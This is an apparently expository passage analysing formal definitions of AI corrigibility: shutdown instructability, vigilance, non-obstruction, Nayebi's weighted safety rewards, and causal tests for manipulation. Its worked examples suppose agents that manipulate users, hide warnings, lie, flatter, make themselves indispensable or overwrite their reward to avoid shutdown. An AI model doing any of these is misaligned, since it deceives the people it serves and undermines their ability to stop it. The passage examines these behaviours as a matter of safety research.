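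The agent could also hide the sensor and frighten the principal into asking for shutdown every time. A principal who always asks is vigilant, so this policy also qualifies.

| What the agent does | When she asks for a stop | Expected utility | Instructable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sensor | In the bad case | 0.9 | Yes |
| Hides the sensor | Never | 0.7 | Yes |
| Hides it and frightens her | Always | 0 | Yes |

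Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The second row is a counterexample, because the agent avoids shutdown one time in ten by withholding information. It could even announce "all clear" every time. An announcement that never varies carries no information, so the human's correct expectation would still be 0.7 and she would still count as vigilant.

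The agent still cannot withhold so much information that the principal lets it continue when stopping is better given what she knows. Suppose the bad case has probability 0.4. If she can't see the sensor, continuing has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a vigilant principal always asks for a stop. If the agent says "all clear" and she believes it, she isn't vigilant and the policy fails. An agent with a reason to keep running would do better to show her the sensor, because she would then let it run 60% of the time.

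The threshold in this example is a probability of 1/3, below which the agent can hide the sensor and run every time. The definition therefore protects the principal from agents that are harmful on average, but it allows an agent that is beneficial on average to conceal the occasions when running would be harmful.

One could tighten the definition by using the agent's information instead of the principal's. In the bad case, the agent knows that continuing is worth −2, so it would have to show her the sensor or stop without being asked. But an agent that knew of a danger it couldn't explain to her would then also have to stop, or somehow get her to ask it to stop.

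Carey says the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information the overseer needs to stay vigilant. Such a theory would be valuable, but it wouldn't address the sensor in this example, because the principal needs no information to stay vigilant.

### Using the conditions as constraints

Since none of the earlier algorithms guarantees instructability without strong assumptions, Carey and Everitt propose a new one. The agent maximises its reward R, but only among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any policy meets all three conditions, the algorithm returns an instructable one.

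This works well for the original chatbot. If R is the time spent talking, an unconstrained chatbot always runs. The constraints leave three policies, and the algorithm selects respect-obey because it is the only one under which the chatbot ever talks.

The outcome is worse in the sensor example. If R is the time spent running, hiding the sensor scores 1, showing it scores 0.9, and frightening the principal scores 0. All three policies meet the constraints, so the algorithm chooses the highest-scoring one, which is to hide the sensor.

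Vigilance and caution also pose a practical difficulty, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge, because both depend on U, the principal's true utility function. Designers who could write U down could have the agent maximise it. Corrigibility is meant to help when designers have got the utility function wrong, so an algorithm that needs the right one as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require full knowledge of U. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the principal, designers could train the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. To encourage caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance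 with probability one is a strict requirement.

Obedience depends on what counts as shutdown, but not on U. Carey and Everitt write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

### Comparison with the original criteria for corrigibility

Instructability matches some of the four criteria that Soares and colleagues set for corrigible agents better than others.

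Obedience covers accepting shutdown but not accepting the programmers' attempts to alter the agent while it runs, which Soares and colleagues also included.

Obedience is stricter than Soares and colleagues' requirement when the wire that carries the stop request breaks. They would accept an agent that merely told its programmers about the break, but if nothing else would stop the agent, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) falls below one and the agent is disobedient. A camera that lets the principal watch the agent comes before her request in the causal chain, so only vigilance can protect it. As with the sensor, an agent that does well on average could leave the camera broken.

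Instructability requires nothing of created agents except that they stop. An agent could launch a helper that has no stop button and manipulates people, as long as the agent reliably shuts the helper down on request and the principal remains vigilant. Soares and colleagues would allow new agents only if they were corrigible themselves. In its many-round setting, *Core Safety Values* similarly requires every launched agent to meet the same conditions in all later rounds.

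The match is weakest on manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that an instructable agent may still influence the principal's moods, preferences, and non-shutdown instructions. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The agent must do enough good to outweigh the harm, since a vigilant principal would otherwise stop it. Under the same condition, it may even manipulate her into being vigilant.

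Soares and colleagues' stricter requirements for score-maximising agents also forbid any incentive to cause a shutdown request. Instructability has no such requirement, so an agent that frightens the principal into requesting shutdown still qualifies. Thorstad deliberately omits the ban on such incentives from his version of the shutdown problem because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That is a good reason to permit some provoked requests, but it doesn't apply when the principal is frightened into giving up an agent worth 0.7 to her.

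Soares and colleagues also wrote about what an agent *attempts*, whereas instructability concerns only what it does and the consequences. Carey and Everitt grant that definitions based on intention have some appeal, but they see it as an advantage that their own definition is easier to test. A tester doesn't need to access the agent's internals or assume that it maximises anything.

Obedience is the easiest condition to test, because a tester can send a request and see whether the agent stops. But trials cannot establish that the agent will stop with probability one. If it stops 300 times out of 300, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Vigilance is harder to test, because the tester must know what the principal knew and how much she valued the outcomes.

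### A property of an agent and a human together

Carey and Everitt stress that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and a particular interaction, because vigilance depends on how that human's decision responds to what the agent does.

Whether a chatbot's policy is shutdown instructable can depend on its user. In the original example, the chatbot manipulates its user and then obeys her, but she misjudges what she wants, and her expected utility is −1/2. If the same chatbot has a user who sees through manipulation, then H = L whatever the chatbot does. This user asks for a stop exactly when she should, her expected utility is 1/2, and the policy is instructable.

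The dependence can also count against a well-behaved agent. Suppose a user never asks for a stop, perhaps because she forgets that the window is open. Respect-obey then doesn't ensure vigilance, even though the chatbot neither manipulates nor disobeys her. It runs all the time, and her expected utility is 0. To be instructable, the chatbot would also have to, for example, remind her that it is still running or stop by itself when she seems to have lost interest. Carey and Everitt regard the need for constant supervision as a drawback of the definition, so they also consider shutdown alignment, which doesn't depend on the principal asking for a stop.

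A company that tests a chatbot on attentive volunteers therefore learns little about whether it will be instructable with tired or trusting customers. Suppose that 90% of users see through the manipulation and 10% don't. The chatbot that manipulates and obeys then has an average value of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.4 across all users, so it is beneficial. But vigilance fails in the 5% of conversations where a susceptible user doesn't value the conversation and lets it continue. The chatbot is therefore not instructable for the population as a whole, and each susceptible user loses 0.5 on average.

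## What instructability guarantees when the human changes her mind

A user who forgets that a chatbot is still running will never ask it to stop. The chatbot could spare her the trouble by working out for itself when she would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if, for every set of influences *pa* on the principal's decision that can occur,

E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa] implies P(S=0 | pa) = 1.

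The agent must be certain to stop whenever stopping is better for the principal, given her information. The formula does not include her request H. Carey and Everitt compare this to proposals for AI systems that act as fiduciaries, serving their users' interests without waiting for instructions. Such a system would usually infer what its user wants from earlier interactions or other data.

### Stopping at the right time while disobeying

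The manipulate-invert policy is shutdown aligned, although the chatbot always does the opposite of what its user asks. Its manipulation reverses her request, so doing the opposite carries out her real wish, and the chatbot stops exactly when she doesn't value the conversation. Four of the chatbot's eight policies are shutdown aligned: manipulate-invert and the three instructable ones.

A policy that is aligned and cautious is beneficial. The proof is the same as the one for instructability, but without the first two steps, because an aligned agent by definition stops when stopping is better.

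Every instructable policy is aligned, since a vigilant principal asks for a stop whenever stopping is better and the agent would not otherwise stop, and an obedient agent then stops. The converse fails for manipulate-invert, but an aligned policy is instructable if it is also obedient and cautious. An aligned agent stops without being asked whenever stopping is better, so the principal counts as vigilant even if she is asleep.

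Carey and Everitt introduce alignment because they think instructability requires constant supervision. But their definitions require supervision only for agents that would otherwise run when they shouldn't, so an aligned agent already ensures vigilance. Manipulate-invert isn't instructable only because it disobeys.

### When the agent can't be sure what she wants

Manipulate-invert works because the chatbot can decode the request perfectly. Suppose instead that manipulation reverses the requests of half the users and has no effect on the rest, and that the chatbot can't tell which users are which. Once it has manipulated a user, she is equally likely to want it to stop or carry on, whichever she requests. An aligned chatbot must stop for every user who doesn't value the conversation, so after manipulating her it would have to stop regardless of her request. To talk to anyone, it must therefore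 avoid manipulating its users and do as they ask.

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 generalises this. A shutdown-aligned policy is weakly instructable if:

1. the agent does not always shut down,
2. its choice at D2 determines whether it shuts down,
3. whenever the principal asks for a stop or isn't vigilant, the agent can't rule out that stopping is better for her, and
4. the policy is cautious.

The result is only weak instructability because nothing in these conditions makes the agent obey requests that the principal would never make.

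The theorem depends mainly on the third condition, and the printed formula for it is stronger than this verbal version. Under the formula, if there is any chance of a request to stop, the agent must be unsure whatever it observes, even an honest request to carry on. An aligned agent that was always unsure would always have to stop, which the condition against constant shutdown forbids. Taken literally, the theorem therefore applies only where the principal never asks for a stop, and it excludes even respect-obey, the policy of leaving the user alone and doing what she asks. The verbal version is the useful one, and the chatbot in the example obeys because of it.

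This reason for obedience lasts only as long as the agent is uncertain. If the chatbot learns to tell which users its manipulation affects, it can go back to inverting those users' requests and still be aligned.

### Being no worse off, whatever she wants

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a test of whether people are in control of an AI. The AI passes if switching it on would not leave them worse off, both for their actual goals and for a whole range of other goals they might have. Turner called such an AI non-obstructive. An adviser that gets its client to buy blue shoes whatever she wanted beforehand obstructs most of the preferences she might have had. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting AI to be corrigible, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

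Carey and Everitt put both conjectures into mathematical form. They say that a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if the principal does at least as well with it as she would if the agent stopped:

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

The sign has to be "at least". An agent that always stops is obedient and ensures vigilance, but it only ties with shutdown.

A change of mind consists of two interventions, one replacing the principal's utility function and the other replacing her rule for deciding whether to ask for a stop. If she stops liking the chatbot, for example, the first might make a conversation worth −1 to her, and the second might make her ask it to stop. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every one of them. The policy stays the same, although the agent may act differently because her requests differ.

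An obedient agent can fail this test if the principal's values change but her behaviour doesn't change to match. If she comes to dislike the chatbot but keeps telling it to carry on, it will carry on. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that she remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. By their Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all such changes.

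### Why the equivalence holds

Suppose a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance, and the principal changes her mind in a way that preserves vigilance. The agent is then still obedient. Her new values can't affect whether it stops, because U comes after S in the causal chain, and her new way of deciding doesn't matter, because do(H=0) overrides it. So P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is still 1. (The last line of this calculation in the paper gives the probability as 0, and Carey's thesis repeats the slip.) Obedience and vigilance then ensure that she does at least as well as if the agent had stopped, as in the proof that instructable policies are beneficial.

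To show the converse, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the two properties and construct a case in which the principal changes her mind and therefore regrets not having stopped the agent.

If vigilance fails, they leave the human's behaviour unchanged and lower her utility in the situations where she should have asked for a stop. Suppose again that the chatbot tries to manipulate every user and then obeys, and that 90% of users see through the manipulation. The average utility is 0.4, against 0 for shutdown. In 5% of conversations, a susceptible user lets the chatbot continue although she doesn't value the conversation, and her utility is −1. If it were −10, the average would be 0.45 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.05, and shutdown would be better. This change preserves vigilance wherever she had it, because it only lowers her utility where she had already failed to be vigilant.

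We can expose a disobedient agent by finding a situation in which it might ignore a request to stop, then changing the principal so that she makes that request and is harmed if the agent ignores it. Suppose that a chatbot always runs and every user values the conversation. Nobody asks it to stop, and each user gets 1. If we change a user so that she asks for a stop and loses 10 if the chatbot continues, she gets −10, whereas shutdown would have given her 0. Changing only her values would not have exposed this chatbot, because as long as she never asks for a stop, any change that makes stopping better for her also means that she is no longer vigilant.

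Carey and Everitt conclude that their strict definition is justified because no weaker requirement would guarantee that the human is in control. This is true if nobody can say how much she might lose. But the proof allows her to have any values, including values under which the agent's particular fault is extremely harmful. If an agent disobeys one request in a million and otherwise gives her a utility of 1, a single act of disobedience must reduce her utility by about a million before shutdown becomes the better choice. Turner defined non-obstruction relative to a chosen set of goals, and such an agent might well count as non-obstructive over a realistic set.

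### A user who wants to be obeyed

Manipulate-invert shows what alignment doesn't guarantee. Suppose the user stops caring about the conversation and simply wants the chatbot to obey her, so she gets 1 if it does what she asks and −1 if it doesn't. The manipulation still works on her.

| What she used to want | What she asks for | What the chatbot does | Her utility | Her utility if it had stopped |
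|---|---|---|---|---|
| To carry on | Stop | Carries on | −1 | 1 |
| To stop | Carry on | Stops | −1 | −1 |

Her expected utility is −1, compared with 0 for shutdown, so the policy is obstructive. (The paper's formula sets her new utility equal to her request, so the chatbot's behaviour would not affect it, but these payoffs produce the figures Carey and Everitt report.) Under respect-obey she would get 1 every time.

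Manipulate-invert also fails after an ordinary change in behaviour, which matters if few people value obedience for its own sake. Suppose her values stay the same but she learns to see through the manipulation and now asks for what she really wants. The chatbot still does the opposite of what she asks, so it runs exactly when she doesn't value the conversation, and her expected utility is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The change preserves vigilance, since she asks for a stop whenever the chatbot is about to run against her wishes. A respect-obey chatbot would still give her 0.5.

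Carey and Everitt acknowledge that some other restriction on the changes might make every aligned policy non-obstructive. Every instructable policy would then be non-obstructive too, because instructable policies are aligned.

### Changes that the theorem leaves out

Caution does not appear in Theorem 14, so Carey and Everitt point out that a non-obstructive agent may avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The chatbot that deletes its user's copies of her accounts leaves her at −3 if it runs and −5 if it stops, so it outperforms shutdown. It would fail Turner's own test, which compares switching the AI on with never switching it on, in which case she would still have had her accounts. Carey and Everitt compare running with stopping after the agent has acted at D1.

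The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, which leaves a wider gap. Suppose every user values the conversation, and the chatbot flatters its users so effectively that none would ask it to stop, although it would obey if one did. This chatbot is instructable, because nobody has a reason to stop it. Now suppose a user comes to dislike the conversation but remains too charmed to end it. She gets −1, and shutdown would give her 0. Since she is no longer vigilant, the theorem doesn't cover this change, even though the chatbot's flattery left her unable to act on her new wishes.

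The theorem's guarantee therefore covers a principal who changes her mind and acts on it, but it does not require the agent to preserve her ability to act on values she doesn't yet have.

### Knowing enough to impose the constraints

Carey and Everitt mention a variant of their constrained optimisation that replaces the three conditions with an alignment constraint and guarantees only alignment. In the chatbot example, if the reward is the time spent talking, the variant has no basis for choosing between respect-obey and manipulate-invert, because the chatbot talks to half of its users under both. If manipulated users talked even slightly longer, the variant would choose manipulate-invert. The obedience constraint in the original algorithm rules out that choice.

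Both versions of the algorithm are circular, and therefore hard to use, because they need the principal's true utility function U, and designers who knew U could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt add in a footnote that instructability could still help with non-obstruction, and the chatbot example supports them. Manipulate-invert gives the user an expected utility of 0.5, the highest that any policy can give her, so an agent that maximised U might well adopt it. She would then lose out as soon as she learned to see through the manipulation.

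Carey and Everitt would approximate vigilance and caution with debate, interpretability tools and penalties on side effects, and use indifference methods to remove the incentive to lie. For vigilance, this is more promising than the circularity makes it seem. A designer only needs to know when stopping is better, and the guarantee still holds if the principal requests shutdown too often. For example, a factory can tell its operators to stop a machine whenever any of ten warning lights comes on, even if eight of the lights usually mean nothing, and it doesn't have to write down anyone's utility function to do so. However, the list of warnings must cover every bad situation, including those the agent conceals, which debate and interpretability tools would have to reveal.

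If the stakes are limited, a human who sometimes fails to ask for a stop when she should may still lose little on average. Suppose she fails in this way with probability q, and an obedient agent can never leave her more than B worse off than if it had stopped. Her average loss compared with shutdown is then at most qB. With q = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if B is 10 but 100 if B is 10,000. Better oversight reduces q and penalties on side effects may reduce B, but neither makes the guarantee exact.

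A penalty on irreversible effects would support caution by discouraging the chatbot from deleting the accounts. But the penalty might not apply if a user slowly forgot how to keep them herself, even though that would make the chatbot just as hard to do without.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, criticises earlier causal work for assuming access to an explicit human utility function. Nayebi tries to secure obedience by making it worth more to the agent than any gain from the task.

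Nayebi's argument that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' demands applies to problems with three special features. The agent can shut itself off, after which it earns 0 for ever. It can overwrite its reward, so that every later step earns a constant more than twice the best task reward. Some catastrophes earn a positive reward, because the designer failed to penalise them.

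Suppose that the best task reward is 1 per step, that the constant is 2.1, and that each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Doing the task forever is worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Overwriting its reward is worth 0.9 × 2.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.9 to the agent, even if it earns nothing in the step in which it does so. The agent prefers overwriting its reward to doing the task, and prefers either to shutting down. Raising the task reward doesn't help, because the constant rises with it. The result shows that a reward can't meet the demands in every such problem, though one might still meet them in a particular problem, such as one where the agent can't reach its own reward.

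The remedy is easiest to follow in Nayebi's one-round game. The assistant can send the human messages, and then has three choices: disable the off switch and act, propose an action and wait for her answer, or shut itself off. Five rewards apply:

- **Deference** is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting off unasked.
- **Access to the switch** falls below 0 if the assistant changes the probability that the switch works.
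- **Truthfulness** is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact** falls below 0, to −1 at worst, if its action changes how achievable various other goals are.
- **The task reward** lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety rewards. Suppose B is 10 and the smallest impact penalty that matters is 0.1. Weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1, in the order of the list, then meet Nayebi's conditions. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 2 × 313 = 626 in deference and gains at most 404 + 201 + 20 = 625 from truthfulness, low impact and the task together, so it waits.

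This sum is a single number, so having several rewards isn't enough to escape the impossibility result. The deference reward helps because it rewards waiting directly, and the one-round game helps because it has no action for overwriting rewards. Nayebi also suggests building the agent's values into its code and penalising any change to them as an impact.

### What the ranking guarantees

In the one-round game, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch as it is, doesn't lie and minimizes its impact. It pursues the task only once it has met these conditions. This is true whatever the human knows and however often she gives the wrong answer. If she changes her mind and refuses permission, the assistant stops, so it meets Theorem 14's obedience requirement. But it needs her approval for every action, which increases the burden of supervision, and it won't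 shut itself off even when it can see that it should.

The design does less to ensure vigilance. An assistant can avoid lying by sending no message, so the truthfulness reward doesn't require it to mention a danger. The task reward might give it a reason to, but only if that reward reflects what the human wants.

Nayebi's result on human benefit assumes that the human is vigilant and cautious. It also measures her benefit by the assistant's own task reward, so it assumes the correct utility function that the design was meant to do without. This is easy to fix, because the assistant waits whatever the task reward is. One can instead define vigilance, caution and benefit by what she really values, and Carey and Everitt's theorem still applies. She must then judge correctly when to refuse, without help from a task reward that may be mistaken.

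Nayebi allows for errors in learning the rewards and in planning. The bound on the probability of a safety failure is proportional to the combined error, and it depends heavily on how far apart the weights are. With the weights above, the bound is about 11 times the error, so an error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to about 11%. With weights of 700, 402, 401, 400 and 1, the same error allows a probability of only up to about 0.06%.

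The theorem for many rounds, which also covers agents that create other agents, needs a much stronger assumption. Let γ be the discount factor, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Nayebi requires each safety margin to be larger than 2γ / (1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for low impact can't exceed that reward's own weight, but the conditions on the weights make the sum more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/9, which means γ must be below 1/10.

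The guarantee therefore covers only agents that care about the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. Such an agent has little reason to resist shutdown anyway. With γ = 0.1, overwriting the reward in the earlier example is worth about 0.23, while doing the task is worth up to 1.11. An agent that carries out long projects needs a γ much closer to 1. In its longer preprint, *Core Safety Values* suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but widening them cannot satisfy this condition, because the sum grows with the margins.

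The preprint calls the design implementable and proposes ways to measure each reward in a language model. For example, deference could be the probability the model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness could be its score on factual questions. The version published in 2026 states more cautiously that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the agent's values. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. One could build an agent that runs some computer program and misbehaves only if the program finishes, so a procedure that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps instead and argues that this is feasible. The check is meant to show that the probability of misbehaviour within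 those steps is exactly zero, which trial runs can't do. An agent that guesses a random 20-digit number, and misbehaves only if it matches a hidden password, would pass as many trials as a tester could realistically run.

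## Incentive, intention and effect as tests of manipulation

An agent can keep its principal from asking it to stop, without disobeying her or lying, by flattering her, tiring her out or changing the subject. Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible agent not attempt to manipulate its programmers, but nobody can check a design against this requirement without knowing what counts as an attempt. Carey and Everitt expect that formalising this requirement directly would need a formal definition of intention.

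Causal models can be used to test for manipulation in three ways. The incentive test checks whether influencing the principal's request would help the agent score higher. The intention test checks whether the agent chose its action in order to influence the request. The effect test checks for vigilance, which means that the principal still requests a stop when she should, whatever the agent's reasons for acting.

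### One bored user

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example now obeys every request and can tell that its user is bored. Continuing the conversation is worth −1 to her and stopping is worth 0, so she will ask the chatbot to stop unless it manipulates her into letting it continue. The chatbot scores 10 if the conversation continues and loses 1 for the effort of manipulating her, so it manipulates her and scores 9 instead of 0.

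The incentive test keeps the manipulation and its cost but sets the user's request to what it would have been if the chatbot had not manipulated her. The score falls from 9 to −1, so the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

The intention test makes the opposite change. Suppose the chatbot left her alone and she was certain to let it carry on anyway. It would then score 10, which is at least as good as 9, so it would have no reason left to manipulate her. It therefore manipulates her in order to influence the request.

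The effect test compares −1 with 0. Stopping is better for her and she doesn't ask for it, so she isn't vigilant.

All three tests flag this chatbot, partly because it obeys requests. A chatbot that ignored requests would score 10 without manipulating anyone, so it would have no motive to influence what its users asked for.

### Defining intention

The intention test comes from work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner in 2018. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative with a lower expected score, and R the score. The agent intends to influence the variables in a set Z if

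E_π′[R_{Z_π}] ≥ E_π[R]

and no smaller part of Z meets this condition. The left side is the expected score of the alternative policy when the variables in Z take the values they would have had under the actual policy.

The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons for an action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to donate. If all three were guaranteed whether or not she donated, she would keep her money, so she intends all three. The donation also puts her on a mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because the three benefits are enough to explain her choice.

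Carey adds an inverse version, which tests whether the agent's policy would do as badly as the alternative if it no longer influenced Z. The two versions give the same result in all the chatbot and machine examples here.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define an intention to bring about a particular outcome. The agent must intend to influence the variable, and the outcome must be possible under its policy and the best one for the agent. Ward and colleagues show that this definition gives the wrong result for a recommender that uses addictive videos to keep people watching. The recommender does best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot bring this about. Under the 2018 definition, it intends people to watch when they fall asleep, but not when its videos keep them watching.

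Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting assigns a value to every one of the model's random terms. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if that outcome belongs to a smallest collection of outcomes that, if fixed in their settings, would make some alternative policy at least as good. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision affects.

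The effects that count as intended depend on which alternative the chatbot's behaviour is compared with. Suppose that half of the chatbot's users are bored, that manipulation carries no penalty, and that it reverses every manipulated user's request. The chatbot manipulates only the bored users, so everyone lets it carry on. If the alternative is leaving everyone alone, it intentionally causes the bored users to stay. If the alternative is manipulating everyone, it intentionally causes the *interested* users to stay, because manipulation would have driven them away. The definition needs only one suitable alternative from a reference set, so a tester who doesn't want to count ordinary restraint as an attempt to influence people must leave "manipulate everyone" out of that set.

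Deception can be defined using the same idea, as intentionally causing somebody to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Suppose the chatbot tells a bored user that her friend is about to join the conversation, knowing that this is false, and she stays because she believes it. The chatbot intends her false belief as a means to her staying, so it deceives her. If it mistakenly believes that the friend is coming, it isn't deceiving her. Flattery may involve no false belief, so a ban on deception would not rule out every kind of manipulation.

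Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives share the same graphical condition, so removing every causal path from the decision through the variable to the score rules out both. If such a path remains, one can be present without the other.

### Where the tests disagree

In the table, "yes" means that the test flags the behaviour as manipulation of the stop request.

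| Behaviour | Incentive | Intention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery for the sake of ratings alone | No | No | Yes |
| Flattery for ratings, with a small bonus if the user stays | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flattery that the chatbot wrongly expects to work | No | Yes | No |
| A false story that makes an inattentive principal watchful | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest warning | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, flattering the user adds 3 to the chatbot's score through ratings and subtracts 1 for effort. The score doesn't depend on whether she stays. The chatbot flatters her for the net gain of 2. She also stops asking it to leave, a by-product that can occur under causal indifference.

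In the second row, the chatbot earns another 0.5 if she stays, so flattery scores 2.5. Flattery would score only 2 without its influence on her request, so the chatbot has an incentive to influence it. But if good ratings were guaranteed, leaving her alone would score 3, more than the 2.5 for flattery. The ratings are enough to explain the flattery, so the chatbot doesn't intend to influence the request.

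This verdict depends oddly on how much effort flattery takes. If the bonus were 10, flattery would score 12, and guaranteed good ratings would no longer make leaving her alone score as high. The ratings and the request would then both count as intended, although the ratings alone would still justify the effort. With these figures, influence on the request counts as intended once the bonus exceeds 1, the amount subtracted for effort. If flattery took no effort, any bonus above zero would be enough.

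The third row shows a failed attempt at manipulation. The chatbot earns 10 if the user stays, and it believes flattery will keep her, but this user recognizes the flattery and always asks for a stop when bored. Carey notes that the intention test uses the agent's beliefs, while the incentive test uses the actual world. The chatbot intends to influence her but has no real influence to exploit. It also passes the effect test, but only because its flattery could never work on her. If the same policy had worked on one bored user in ten, it would have failed that test, since vigilance must hold with probability one.

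The fourth row again uses the machine that has a fault with probability 0.2. Running it is worth 4 to the principal if it is sound and −10 if it is faulty, while stopping it is worth 0 if it is sound and −1 if it is faulty. A gauge in front of her shows any fault, but she has stopped paying attention to it and never asks for a stop. Her expected utility is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2. If she acted on the gauge, it would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.

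Suppose the agent's score is her utility. The agent invents a fatal accident at another factory, which frightens her into heeding the gauge. The fright lowers her utility by 0.5, to 2.5. The agent has an incentive to influence her requests and intends to do so, but the lie passes the effect test because she now asks for a stop whenever she should.

In the last row, the agent tells her whenever the gauge shows a fault, and she gets the full 3. If she made the same requests as she would without the warning, she would get only 1.2, so the agent has an incentive. If she were guaranteed to make the right requests, silence would also give her 3, so the intention is present too. Every verdict is the same as for the false story, so none of the tests distinguishes the honest warning from the lie.

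### Manipulating a different decision

The three tests can also miss manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to the principal and handing over the computing power reduces that by 20. Letting the agent continue is worth 80 and stopping it is worth 0, so she is right not to ask for a stop. If the manipulation has no bearing on her stop request, the agent passes all three tests on that request.

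The agent fails the tests if the tester instead examines her decision to hand over the computing power. More computing power serves the agent's goal, and the agent manipulates her to get it. If the agent could produce the cure without it, she would be better off keeping it, since she would have 100 instead of 80. The tests protect only the decisions someone applies them to, and applying the effect test to every decision a person makes would require knowing what the person ought to do in each case, which is much more than knowing when to press a button.

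### Warning without manipulating

Forbidding any incentive or intention to influence the shutdown request would remove the agent's reason to give honest warnings, as causal indifference does. The designer must therefore either ask for warnings separately or find a test that distinguishes legitimate influence from manipulation.

Truthfulness is an obvious first test, and *Core Safety Values* rewards it separately from deference. Requiring truthfulness would rule out the invented accident and allow the warning. It wouldn't rule out a chatbot that truthfully told a bored user about the three people who had enjoyed staying late but left out the three hundred who regretted it.

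Another approach is to measure how far the agent moves the request from what it would have been under a baseline policy. Carey says an *impact incentive* is present if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from its value under the baseline, whether or not the change serves the agent's goal. This test detects flattery for ratings, which the incentive and intention tests miss.

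But it also flags honest warnings. If the baseline is silence, a warning changes the principal's request in the 20% of cases with a fault. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty of λ whenever the request differs from the baseline. Warning the principal gains the agent 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 before the penalty, and the expected penalty is 0.2λ, so the agent keeps quiet if λ is above 9.

The penalty can also create a motive to interfere. Carey points out that penalising impact on a variable gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep that variable near its baseline. Suppose the agent's work produces smoke, and the principal would ask it to stop if she saw the smoke. If the agent had done nothing, there would have been no smoke and no request. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the smoke.

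Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the concern is intentional manipulation, and impact penalties when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent any drift. A stop request fits the second case poorly because the right request depends on the circumstances.

Another test is whether the principal's request still reflects what she wants. After an honest warning, someone who is testing the machine to destruction can let it run, while someone who needs it tomorrow can stop it. Flattery that makes every user stay fails this test because the request no longer depends on what the user wants. But the original chatbot's manipulation reverses the request, so the request still depends perfectly on the principal's wishes, in the wrong direction. The test must therefore require that the request depend on her wishes in the right way, which brings back the effect test and requires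 knowing what she values.

The agent may also change what the user values. Suppose the chatbot makes a bored user crave its company, so that continuing is now worth 1 to her. Letting it continue is right by her new values, so the chatbot passes the effect test. Applying the test with her old values would flag the chatbot, but it would also flag a teacher whose bored pupil came to love chemistry. The test can be applied with either set of values, but someone has to decide which changes of mind are acceptable.

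### Testing from outside

To apply the incentive test without looking inside the model, an outsider must know what the agent maximises and how its actions affect the world. Even then, her answer may depend on what she treats as the agent, although the machine and its behaviour stay the same. Carey's example is a Q-learner, which learns to predict the reward from each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its goal, it can have an incentive to shape its future surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest prediction, it has no such incentive, and any effect on those surroundings is a side effect.

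An outsider can test for intention using only the agent's behaviour. In 2023, Micah Carroll and colleagues described manipulation in terms of a system that acts as if it were pursuing an incentive, and Ward and colleagues wanted to make such descriptions precise. In Ward and colleagues' test, the tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. A change is evidence that the agent had been acting to bring that outcome about. They prove that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs if the agent behaves optimally under every such intervention and departs from an alternative policy only for a strictly higher score.

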